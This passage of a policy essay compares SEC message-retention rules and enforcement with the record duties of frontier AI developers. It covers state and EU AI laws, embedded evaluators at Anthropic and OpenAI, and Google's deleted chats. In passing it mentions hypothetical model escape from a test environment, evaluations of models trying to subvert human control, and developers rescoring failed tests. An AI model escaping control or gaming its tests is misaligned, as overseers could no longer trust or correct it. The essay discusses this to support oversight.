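The argument about perfection is sound, but few of the firms that paid large fines resembled the one where ten people texted on unrecorded channels. At Goldman Sachs, all of the roughly 30 senior people sampled had used such channels, and at many firms the supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy were breaking it.

Even Qatalyst is a less sympathetic example than the dissent suggests, since its own senior leaders sent some of the messages. The SEC said Qatalyst paid nothing because it had taken substantial steps to comply, reported itself and fixed the problem. SIFMA's later claim that the SEC gave no credit for good-faith efforts is therefore wrong about the case it cites. The commissioners still have a narrower point, because a careful firm had to admit publicly that it had broken the law.

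Investors may have lost nothing directly from the missing messages, but an investigator who never sees a message can't know whether it would have exposed a fraud. The case of Atom Investors, an investment adviser, is an unusually concrete example. In 2021 the SEC subpoenaed Atom while investigating somebody else, and Atom found that it had not kept some of the messages the SEC wanted, including some from senior managers. InvestmentNews' *RIA firm charged by SEC for recordkeeping violations, avoids penalty* quotes the SEC's enforcement director as saying that the gaps "hampered" the investigation. Atom reported the problem and settled in September 2024 without a fine or an admission. The SEC did not say whom it had been investigating or what happened to that investigation, so it is hard to say how serious the damage was.

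The critics' history is also doubtful. Choe and Patrone write that for many years the rules effectively covered only formal communications on paper, until the SEC began applying them to all sorts of electronic messages in 2021. But the SEC had applied the rule to internal and external e-mail in 1997. In 2001, as Sidley notes, it said that the content and audience of a message, paper or electronic, determine whether a firm must keep it. In 2002, it fined five firms over lost e-mail.

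A trader who would once have phoned a colleague or walked across the room now sends a text. Rule 17a-4 has always applied to writing and mostly not to speech, so it now covers a large amount of casual conversation that it used to leave out, though nobody decided that it should. This seems to be the critics' best argument, but it supports a clearer rule about which written messages matter rather than leniency towards managers who discussed deals on WhatsApp.

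### What the industry wants to stop keeping

The trade group SIFMA proposed text for a new rule in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), the letter in which it also attacked the undertakings of outside record keepers. The draft would drop the "business as such" test for communications and require a firm to keep a written message only if it related "substantively" to specified kinds of securities business and passed between certain people.

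Under SIFMA's proposal, a firm would have to keep a message to or from outsiders only if one side was someone who must be registered with the broker-dealer and the other was a customer, a prospective customer or another securities firm. It would have to keep an internal message only if the message went to "multiple natural persons" who must be registered. Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025) says that this focus on registered people would dramatically reduce the number of employees whose messages a firm must keep.

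The table applies the draft to some invented messages. The entries are readings of the text, and the SEC might read it differently.

| Message | Rule 17a-4 now | SIFMA's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A broker texts a customer the price of a bond | Keep | Keep |
| The broker texts the same customer "running ten minutes late" | Unclear | Need not keep |
| A banker texts one supervisor to ask for approval of a lower price | Keep | Apparently need not keep, because only one person receives it |
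| Two bankers argue about the price in comments on a shared document | Unclear | Need not keep |
| Software produces a transcript of a call with the customer | Unclear | Need not keep |

Few people would object to losing the second message. Losing the third is much more worrying, because it is the supervisor's approval from the earlier example of a deal that moved to WhatsApp. SIFMA may not have intended this. In its summary, it describes the proposal as covering client-facing messages, but the draft also includes some internal ones. If the SEC uses the draft, it should at least replace "multiple" with "one or more".

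The exclusion for shared documents is also broad, covering text that people enter into any "collaborative" platform where at least one person can edit or view it. SIFMA's examples are SharePoint, Jira and Google Docs, but a firm could argue that the exclusion also covers its internal chat, since people can view text there too. In the example of the AI developer that tested its model twice, a rule like this could exempt the comments on the draft report and perhaps the chat messages, which were the most candid written evidence.

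SIFMA also wants to exclude what people type into AI tools and what the tools produce, because these are not communications between people. If a broker asks a chatbot to draft a recommendation and sends the result to a customer, the firm would still have to keep the sent message, but not the broker's instructions to the chatbot. AI agents that deal with customers directly are a harder case. An agent is not a registered person, so the draft might not cover its conversations with customers at all, even though a human broker would have to keep the same conversations. Choe and Patrone list messages between AI agents and customers among the new kinds of record that firms have to think about.

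### The safe harbor

A safe harbor is a set of conditions under which a firm cannot be in breach. SIFMA's proposed safe harbor would protect any broker-dealer that had "established and maintained" policies reasonably designed to keep the required messages. A failure to keep messages would not create a presumption that the policies were inadequate. SIFMA wants this because it says the SEC applied strict liability, under which a firm is liable for failing to keep messages however hard it tried to keep them.

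Some protection of this kind would be fair to firms like Qatalyst. But SIFMA's draft does not expressly require a firm to enforce its policies or check whether they work. Goldman and Barclays could have argued that their written bans were reasonably designed and that the employees were at fault. The draft would keep the separate duty to supervise staff, so the SEC could still have charged the two firms with breaching that duty, though it would have lost the simpler charge that doesn't depend on judging a firm's efforts.

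A better safe harbor would also require evidence. For example, a firm might have to sample senior employees' messages once a year, with privacy safeguards, and punish any violations it found. The safe harbor would then protect a firm where ten employees sent stray texts, but not one where everyone sampled was breaking the policy.

ICI and the Investment Adviser Association made a similar request in a joint letter on 1 May 2026. They asked the SEC to create a safe harbor and not to impose strict liability, and warned that storing more messages creates privacy and cybersecurity risks. The letter concerns the separate rule for investment advisers, so granting the request would not change Rule 17a-4.

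Gibson Dunn expects that some at the SEC may resist SIFMA's proposals because the agency finished modernising Rule 17a-4 only in 2022. That is a weak reason, because the 2022 amendments dealt with how firms store and produce records and did not change which messages they must keep.

### Arete and the argument from vagueness

While its leaders criticised the rule, the SEC was defending it in court. In *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, the SEC accused former representatives of a broker-dealer of recommending shares in an oil and gas offering that turned out to be a fraud. It alleged that they did this outside the firm's approved business, a practice known as "selling away", didn't tell investors they were being paid for it, and used text messages to hide what they were doing. Choe and Patrone describe the court's ruling of 27 February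 2026 on the defendants' motions to dismiss.

The only charge against the broker-dealer itself, Arete, was failing to keep the texts. Arete replied that the rule's phrase "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague. Under US law a rule can be invalid if the people it binds cannot tell what it forbids, and an agency must give fair notice before it punishes anyone. Arete argued that the SEC had never given useful guidance on the phrase, that no court had interpreted it, and that the SEC had extended the rule to text messages through settlements, which do not bind anyone else. It also cited the criticisms by Atkins, Peirce and Uyeda.

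The judge was unconvinced, and found it hard to imagine what "as such" could refer to except a broker-dealer's business. The texts in the case concerned soliciting customers, investments, approvals and fundraising, which the judge considered fundamental to that business. Arete also argued that a violation found throughout an industry shows that the standard is unclear, but the judge answered that repetition does not excuse misconduct. The judge noted that Peirce and Uyeda, who dissented in Qatalyst, had themselves concluded that the rules needed modernising, and said that the existing rules apply as written until that happens.

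The ruling is narrower than the quotation suggests. Texts that solicit customers are an easy case, and a court can reject a vagueness complaint about them without deciding whether a firm must keep a message about a late train. The ruling also comes from a single trial court, at a stage when the judge must assume the SEC's allegations are true.

The judge dismissed one of the SEC's fraud theories, which was that two of the representatives had violated section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main antifraud provision, by using off-channel messages to hide their conduct. But the judge allowed the SEC to pursue the same two people for aiding and abetting Arete's recordkeeping violation. They allegedly knew that Arete banned texting and texted anyway to avoid its review, and the judge inferred from this that they knew the firm would not keep the messages.

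The large settlements punished firms, but if the aiding-and-abetting claim succeeds, individuals could also be liable for taking a conversation off the record. Choe and Patrone worry that the ruling leaves open whether switching channels for any reason, even convenience, could make someone liable. But the alleged conduct is much worse than that, and a later court could easily limit the ruling to people who wanted to avoid review.

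Choe and Patrone also note that the SEC could have dropped the recordkeeping charge when it amended its complaint in April 2025, but kept it. The current SEC evidently still finds the rule useful when unrecorded messages accompany an alleged fraud.

### Apex and the cost of settling early

The second court case concerned the terms of a settlement. Apex Clearing, a broker-dealer, settled in August 2024 and had to accept remedial measures on top of its fine. Such measures automatically disqualify a broker-dealer from FINRA membership. The firm must then apply to stay in the industry, and FINRA supervises it more closely, at considerable cost. In January 2025 the SEC settled with twelve more firms, three of them broker-dealers, without imposing the measures that trigger disqualification.

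Apex and other firms that had settled earlier asked the SEC for the same treatment. The SEC refused in April 2025 by two votes to one and called the request "settlor's remorse". The dissenting commissioner said the SEC had not explained why it treated firms with the same underlying violation so differently. Only three commissioners were in office at the time, so at least one of the two dissenters in Qatalyst must have voted to keep the harsher terms.

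In *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (25 August 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let stand the SEC's refusal to change the settlement. The question before the judges was narrower than whether the settlement was fair. They held that a party who wants to change a final settlement must show a significant change in facts or law, and that a better deal for somebody else does not qualify. Apex pointed to a 2016 case in which the SEC had relaxed a settlement, but in that case the enforcement staff had not objected, the terms were becoming unworkable and the obligations had no end date.

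The judges called the inequity of the outcome "undisputed" and the January firms "lucky". But they wrote that "Apex consented to the hammering", since a party has to agree to a settlement.

The decision follows ordinary legal principles, but it gives firms an incentive to wait. The SEC had spent years encouraging firms to come forward, yet the firms that held out longest got the lightest remedial terms. In the next sweep, a lawyer might reasonably advise a firm to wait unless self-reporting promises a large enough discount. The SEC answered that, in its experience, such differences had not deterred firms from settling.

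### The proposal planned for October

In March 2026 Choe and Patrone wrote that the SEC had not put changes to these rules on its agenda. On 7 July the SEC published a new list of planned rules, which includes a "Rule 17a-4 'Business as Such' Clarification". Proskauer (2026) gives its expected date as October 2026. A separate item covers the advisers' recordkeeping rule. Sidley reports that the SEC labels both items as deregulatory, which suggests that it wants firms to keep fewer records. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) says that the SEC may clarify the phrase "business as such" or remove it.

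The SEC appears to have published no proposal on "business as such" by early December 2026, so there is no text to compare with SIFMA's draft. The delay may mean little, since the SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026) warns that its dates are uncertain, and Proskauer says that most practitioners don't take them seriously. But the SEC has acted on other items on the agenda. By 2 October, it had proposed changes to the rules on advisers' custody of client assets (Shaw, 2026, *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*). It has also proposed cutting what companies disclose about executive pay, another October item (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*).

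The last amendments to Rule 17a-4 took eighteen months from proposal to compliance date. At that pace, a change proposed in early 2027 would apply from the second half of 2028. Until a change applies, firms have to follow the current rule, even though the SEC's leaders have disowned its recent enforcement.

FINRA can also still fine them. On 30 January 2026 it fined the broker-dealer Benjamin F. Edwards & Co. $750,000 over off-channel communications, when the SEC had brought no similar case for a year. The case number begins with 2022, so FINRA probably opened the matter during the SEC's campaign, which makes the fine weak evidence that FINRA is starting new cases of this kind.

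### The SEC loses its own chair's messages

The SEC's inspector general reported in September 2025 that the agency had lost nearly a year of text messages from the government phone of Gary Gensler, who chaired it during most of the campaign. The lost texts ran from October 2022 to September 2023, when the SEC was fining firms for missing messages. An automatic policy wiped the phone, and IT staff then erased the texts by resetting it to factory settings. The inspector general blamed avoidable errors.

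Critics of the fines welcomed the loss of the texts, which supports their claim that a well-meaning organisation can lose records. But the loss resembles J.P. Morgan's accidental deletion of 47 million e-mails more than the WhatsApp cases. Technicians mistakenly destroyed texts from an official phone, whereas the bankers had chosen channels that their firms could not record.

### Did the fines change behavior?

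The fines would be much easier to defend if they had persuaded people to use recorded channels, but the settlements are poor evidence of whether they did. The number of cases depends on how hard the SEC looks for violations, so the absence of new SEC cases after January 2025 reflects a change of leadership and is almost no evidence of what bankers do on their phones. Much of the conduct in the early rounds also took place before the first large fine in December 2021, too early for the large fines to have deterred it.

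Qatalyst is a more informative example. Its failures continued after the first cases despite its precautions, but the later cases led it to investigate itself and report the failures. One firm's experience can't establish how the rest of the industry reacted, but it suggests that large fines prompt compliance departments to act before they change individual habits.

SIFMA offers some indirect evidence that firms responded. It says the volume of communications firms keep has "expanded enormously", and attributes this to new technology and the SEC's broad reading of the rule. SIFMA gives no figures and has an interest in making the burden sound heavy. Even if the archives have grown, the number of unrecorded messages may not have fallen, since people may be writing more messages overall.

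A useful test would compare the share of employees who used unrecorded channels before and after a fine, sampling the same kinds of employees at the same firms. It would have to allow for people who delete messages because they expect a check. The SEC may already have much of the necessary data in the message samples from its investigations and the compliance consultants' follow-up reports. It could publish the combined results without naming any firm, ideally before it decides how much of the rule to remove.

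## 2023 to 2026: what AI developers must record and which outsiders can see it

No AI law in the United States or the European Union expressly requires AI developers to keep their internal messages, whereas broker-dealers are asking the SEC to reduce the number of messages they must keep. The AI laws passed so far mostly require finished documents, such as published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

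The United States first tried to collect AI safety test results in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report theirs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and the EU's AI Act now covers the same companies.

### Four sets of duties

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and describes outside evaluators' role in them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of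 Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send that office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill calls this "a very light-touch approach".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but thought it too vague, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The required frameworks and transparency reports are now identical in the two states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can enforce the law and write further rules.

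Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits start in 2028 and that neither of the other two states requires them.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must write technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, assess and limit "systemic risks". The safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how providers can meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show compliance in some other way.

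| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, with the Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records to create | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries | Much the same as California | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, annual audit | Technical documentation, framework, model reports, incident reports, a track of key decisions |
| Retention | Five years, for redacted material only | Apparently the same as California | The act sets a rule for audit results | Ten years for documentation, five for incident data |
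| Storage format | None | None | None apparent | None |
| Who holds the evidence | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; an EU representative may hold some of it |
| Who may demand it | Attorney general, through an investigation | Department of Financial Services, attorney general | Auditor, attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

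The figures for the Illinois fines come from a fact sheet by the technology vendor Carahsoft. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The SEC fined J.P. Morgan's broker-dealer 125 times as much for not keeping messages.

### Publishing a plan and keeping the evidence

A developer would struggle to alter a published framework secretly, because anyone can save a copy and compare it with later versions. Publication may protect that document better than write-once storage would. But a framework describes what the developer intends to do. To find out what the developer did, an investigator needs the test logs, scoring code, drafts and messages.

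California's law barely covers this evidence. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The clause covers only information that a developer wrote in its risk assessment and then redacted. If a developer blacks out six pages of a 40-page assessment before publishing it, it must keep those six pages. But the clause doesn't require it to keep the results of an embarrassing test that the assessment never mentioned.

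The penalty clause is also narrow. It covers developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make prohibited false statements, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. It does not expressly cover failing to keep the unredacted information, though a court might find another way to punish that. Under Rule 17a-4, by contrast, the SEC can fine a broker-dealer simply for not keeping a record.

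California's incident-reporting requirement has a similar limit. A developer could report on time that a model had escaped its test environment, then delete the logs that would show how. Deleting them might be illegal for other reasons, for instance if the company expected a lawsuit, but the California law imposes no general duty to preserve them. The EU's Code is better here because its signatories must keep the relevant data on a serious incident for at least five years.

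### No lock, and one possible outside copy

None of the four regimes appears to require write-once storage, an audit-trail system or any other technical protection against later changes. A developer could keep its test results in an ordinary editable folder without violating any of the record duties in the table.

New York may be the most likely state to change this. Its Department of Financial Services already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to keep audit trails for cybersecurity, so it has staff who know what such a rule involves. It is uncertain whether the RAISE Act gives the department the power to impose a similar rule on AI developers.

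EU law comes closest to requiring an outside copy. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative must check that the technical documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market, and supply it to the AI Office on request. For the most powerful models, that documentation includes evaluation results. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

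On paper, the representative has a stronger role than a broker-dealer's designated third party, who doesn't have to hold a copy, check anything or warn anyone. But the AI Act doesn't require the representative to be independent. An American developer can apparently appoint its own Irish subsidiary, whose staff answer to the parent company. The representative would then be more like a designated executive officer, and no outsider would hold a copy until the AI Office asked for one. The representative also has to keep only the documentation, not the logs behind it.

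### What the Illinois audits may add

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes work. This could improve recordkeeping indirectly. If a developer promises in its framework to run a certain test before every release, an auditor will probably ask for the results, and the developer will have trouble proving that it ran the test if it has deleted them.

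However, the audit measures compliance with a framework that the developer writes. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" gives its auditor much less to check than one that names its tests and thresholds. An auditor who comes once a year may also never see chat messages that the company deletes after 90 days.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says that the act contains rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. An audit report would help a later investigator, but it could not replace missing logs because it is an auditor's account of the evidence. Federal rules may eventually take the place of some of these duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that a state agency must designate any federal requirements, including audit requirements, that are at least substantially equivalent.

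Illinois also requires large developers to keep a record of internal dissent. They must run an anonymous reporting process, give monthly updates to employees who report concerns, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Davis Wright Tremaine describes this as going beyond California's requirements, although California's SB 53 contains a very similar process. In both states, a report made this way should leave a record that managers can't easily deny having seen.

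### METR at Anthropic

Some developers now let outsiders see far more than these laws require. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, so an evaluator should see the confidential material and report its conclusions.

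EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

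On 5 November METR published two documents about Anthropic. One, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster.

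METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still can't check the reasoning, which matters more than usual because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR also says Anthropic's redaction rights for that assessment covered "any non-public information", which is broader than the predefined categories in the October announcement. The assessment may have run under separate terms, but if it didn't, the categories do very little to limit what Anthropic can redact.

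The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), draws on a private version of the company's August risk report and extensive other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Disagreements of this kind usually stay inside a company, if anyone writes them down, but this one is now public and Anthropic cannot delete it.

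Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is only partly apt because a bank examiner has legal authority, and the bank can't end the examination or black out parts of the findings before they reach the regulator. A regulator therefore gets less from METR than from a bank examiner. But regulators usually keep bank examination reports confidential, whereas METR can publish its findings.

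### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later OpenAI made narrower agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the four, Apollo Research and METR, test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

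Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December, to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects the terms of all four arrangements. The table compares them with METR's at Anthropic.

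| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Its findings, after redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after redactions |
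| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly during training | Findings as the work proceeds, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which is valuable because it makes any refusals public. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access.

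OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how redactions affected their work. OpenAI can also delay publication. Its September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company ignored its own safety rules.

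Transluce is not allowed to publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although outsiders know least about those models. The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so there is a copy that the managers whose work Transluce is assessing do not control. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the terms don't mention any promise to share the findings with a regulator.

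The most unusual term bars Apollo from publishing anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for this, since an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong. But if staff discussed a worrying test result only in conversation, Apollo would need OpenAI's agreement to publish what they said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Employees may also be cautious with evaluators so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

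### What the evaluators take away

The published terms do not appear to let evaluators keep the underlying evidence when they leave. Both companies supply the computers, and OpenAI's protocols call for a secure, on-site environment. Evaluators presumably take away what they know and what the company has cleared for release. Within METR, the confidentiality policy allows only the researchers directly involved to know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename (METR 2026).

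This is sensible security, but it means that the evaluators have access to the logs and not custody of them. If Anthropic lost its logs next year, METR's report would be good evidence that they had existed and of what METR concluded from them, but nobody could check the logs again.

The evaluators also appear to have no duty to produce records. Unlike a broker-dealer's designated third party, METR and the others seem not to have promised any authority that they will hand over records. A regulator could subpoena an evaluator, but by then the evaluator might have lost its login and have little to hand over.

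Anthropic has said it will propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### A list of records that must exist

Rule 17a-3 works because an ordinary event, such as a customer's order, triggers the duty to make a record, and the rule specifies what the record must contain. In the three American state laws, the main triggers are a release, an incident and the end of a set period. Running a safety test is not one of them, so a developer that tests a model five times has no express duty under these laws to make five records.

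Legislators have tried to require AI developers to record their safety tests. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the testing, and to keep those records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, contained almost the same duty. It also required developers to keep documentation of their safety protocols for five years and give the state unredacted versions on request, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments in March 2026 replaced the act's recordkeeping scheme with the one in California law, and the duty to record tests appears to have been dropped, nine months before it would have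 taken effect.

This was a loss because an examiner could test whether a record had "enough detail to replicate" an evaluation by trying to repeat it, much as the SEC can test an audit-trail system by asking a firm to restore a deleted record.

The EU's requirements come closest to Rule 17a-3. The AI Act lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, including its evaluation methods and results. The Code requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. Their model reports must explain why a model's risks are acceptable, describe how they decided to proceed, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These requirements are stricter in one respect than the broker-dealer rules, which seldom require a firm to record its reasons.

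The EU requirements are still only a partial counterpart to Rule 17a-4. A broker-dealer's blotter lists individual transactions, while most of the EU documents are descriptions written afterwards. The Code also lets a signatory keep the information in different systems and compile it when the AI Office asks, which saves effort but gives the company a chance to choose what to include. A developer that rescored a failed test might describe only the final method and result, and argue that the earlier run was a mistake rather than an evaluation.

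One objection to a longer list of required records is that nobody yet knows what should be on it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a good reason not to write a detailed scoring method into law, but a much weaker reason not to require a log of tests. A developer could record the date of a test, the model version, the scoring method, the result and who changed any of them long before researchers agree on what the result means, just as a broker can keep an order memorandum without settling whether the trade was wise.

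## 2023 to 2026: unrecorded talk and work at technology companies

A log of tests would still leave out what a developer's staff said about the results. No court or regulator appears to have studied how often people at AI companies discuss safety without leaving a record. The best evidence about unrecorded talk at an AI company comes from three antitrust cases against Google, which develops the Gemini models. The messages in those cases can show how staff at an AI developer behaved when they expected lawyers to read their messages. But they concerned app stores, search contracts and advertising, so they cannot show whether anyone hid a safety problem.

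### Google's 24-hour chats

In September 2008 Google set many of its internal chats to "history off" by default. Its software then permanently deleted a one-to-one chat after 24 hours if both people had history off, and a group chat if the group had it off. Google's Kent Walker said the change would "help avoid inadvertent retention of instant messages". These details come from the plaintiffs' proposed findings in the case about Google's search business. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* sets out those findings alongside the other filings and the judge's opinion.

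A company that expects a lawsuit in the United States must keep the relevant evidence. Google left it to the employees concerned to turn on chat history when a conversation was relevant. In its motion for sanctions, the Justice Department alleged that few if any did, and that turning history on midway through a conversation saved only the later messages. The department argued that Google should have stopped the automatic deletions in mid-2019, when it could foresee the search case. Google continued them until February 2023, and in the meantime told the government that its legal hold "suspends auto-deletion".

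Google could have stopped deleting chats earlier without difficulty. According to the plaintiffs, it could override the history-off default for every employee, and it turned chat history on for people under a legal hold seven days after hearing that the government would seek sanctions.

Some of the surviving messages show what employees thought the setting was for. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked in one chat, "can we change the setting of this group to history off". Another employee explained that history was off "so that we can speak (more) freely". According to an internal Google analysis, sensitive information was more likely to come up with history off. The government chose these quotations to support its motion, so they don't show how common the motive was, and many employees probably never changed the setting.

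### What the judges did about it

| Case | Finding about the chats | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Epic v. Google* (app store), Judge Donato, 2023 | Google intentionally failed to keep relevant chats, and this harmed the plaintiffs | The jury could assume that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google |
| *United States v. Google* (search), Judge Mehta, August 2024 | Google went on deleting chats after it was told to hold documents; no finding on intent | No sanction |
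| *United States v. Google* (advertising technology), Judge Brinkema, April 2025 | Google showed "systemic disregard" for the rules on preserving evidence | No sanction |

Donato acted under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which reserves the harshest measures for a party that meant to deprive its opponent of evidence. His order, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (Northern District of California, 2023), called a permissive instruction a "reasonable and proportionate remedy". The instruction allowed jurors to hold the missing chats against Google but did not require them to. Epic won, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025 (McKeown, 2025, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*). The jury heard 45 witnesses over 15 days, so nobody can say how much the instruction contributed to the verdict. In a later order, the Northern District of California described a "widespread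 understanding within the company" that staff should discuss sensitive topics in ways that evaded preservation.

In the search case, Mehta was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He thought this explained why the case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages found in earlier cases, such as the one against Microsoft. That is plausible, but Google's employees may also have written few such messages, and the deletions make it impossible to find out. Mehta imposed no sanctions because those the plaintiffs wanted would not have changed his ruling, which already went against Google. But he warned that companies that leave preservation to their employees do so at their "own peril".

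Brinkema reasoned in much the same way. Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports that she thought Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable" but saw no need for sanctions because the government had won on the available evidence. However, she dismissed the claim about advertiser ad networks, according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025). The lost chats might have been irrelevant to that claim, but the government's success on other claims doesn't show that.

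These rulings provide only a weak deterrent. A plaintiff may not need a sanction if the remaining evidence is enough to win. If it isn't, the plaintiff must still use it to prove that the other side meant to destroy evidence before a jury may hold the missing messages against that side.

Google also withheld records it had kept. It trained employees to copy in-house lawyers on anything they wrote about certain contracts, then claimed tens of thousands of documents as confidential legal advice before conceding that they were not. Google dropped the claim for 26 e-mails in a random sample of 210 on which a lawyer had been copied but said nothing. In another message the plaintiffs quoted, an employee advised colleagues to discuss legally sensitive subjects in person and not in writing "of any form". A ban on deleting chats would not have prevented either practice.

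### A duty that begins with a dispute

On 26 January 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that they were updating their standard demands for evidence to cover collaboration tools and "ephemeral messaging" (messages that delete themselves). The new wording applies to preservation letters, requests for further documents in merger reviews, and compulsory demands such as grand jury subpoenas. Covington's *Antitrust agencies clarify their position on companies preservation obligations* (2024) attributes the change to the agencies' concern that companies were not keeping or producing some kinds of document. McDermott's *FTC and DOJ* quotes a Justice Department official as saying that such platforms are "designed to hide evidence", and adds that people who fail to comply could face criminal charges for obstruction of justice.

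The agencies described these obligations as longstanding. The duty still begins only when a company has some reason to expect a lawsuit or investigation, and it covers only what is relevant to that dispute, so the guidance does not create a general recordkeeping rule. A broker-dealer, by contrast, must keep business messages from the moment they are sent, whether or not anyone expects a dispute.

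The timing would matter in the earlier example of an AI developer that tests its model twice. Suppose the staff argue about the second score in March 2026, in a chat that deletes itself after a day, and the harm occurs in September 2027. If nobody at the time of the chat had reason to expect a dispute, the company has probably broken no duty to preserve evidence, and its lawyers can put a legal hold only on whatever is left. A broker-dealer would have had to keep the same chat until March 2029.

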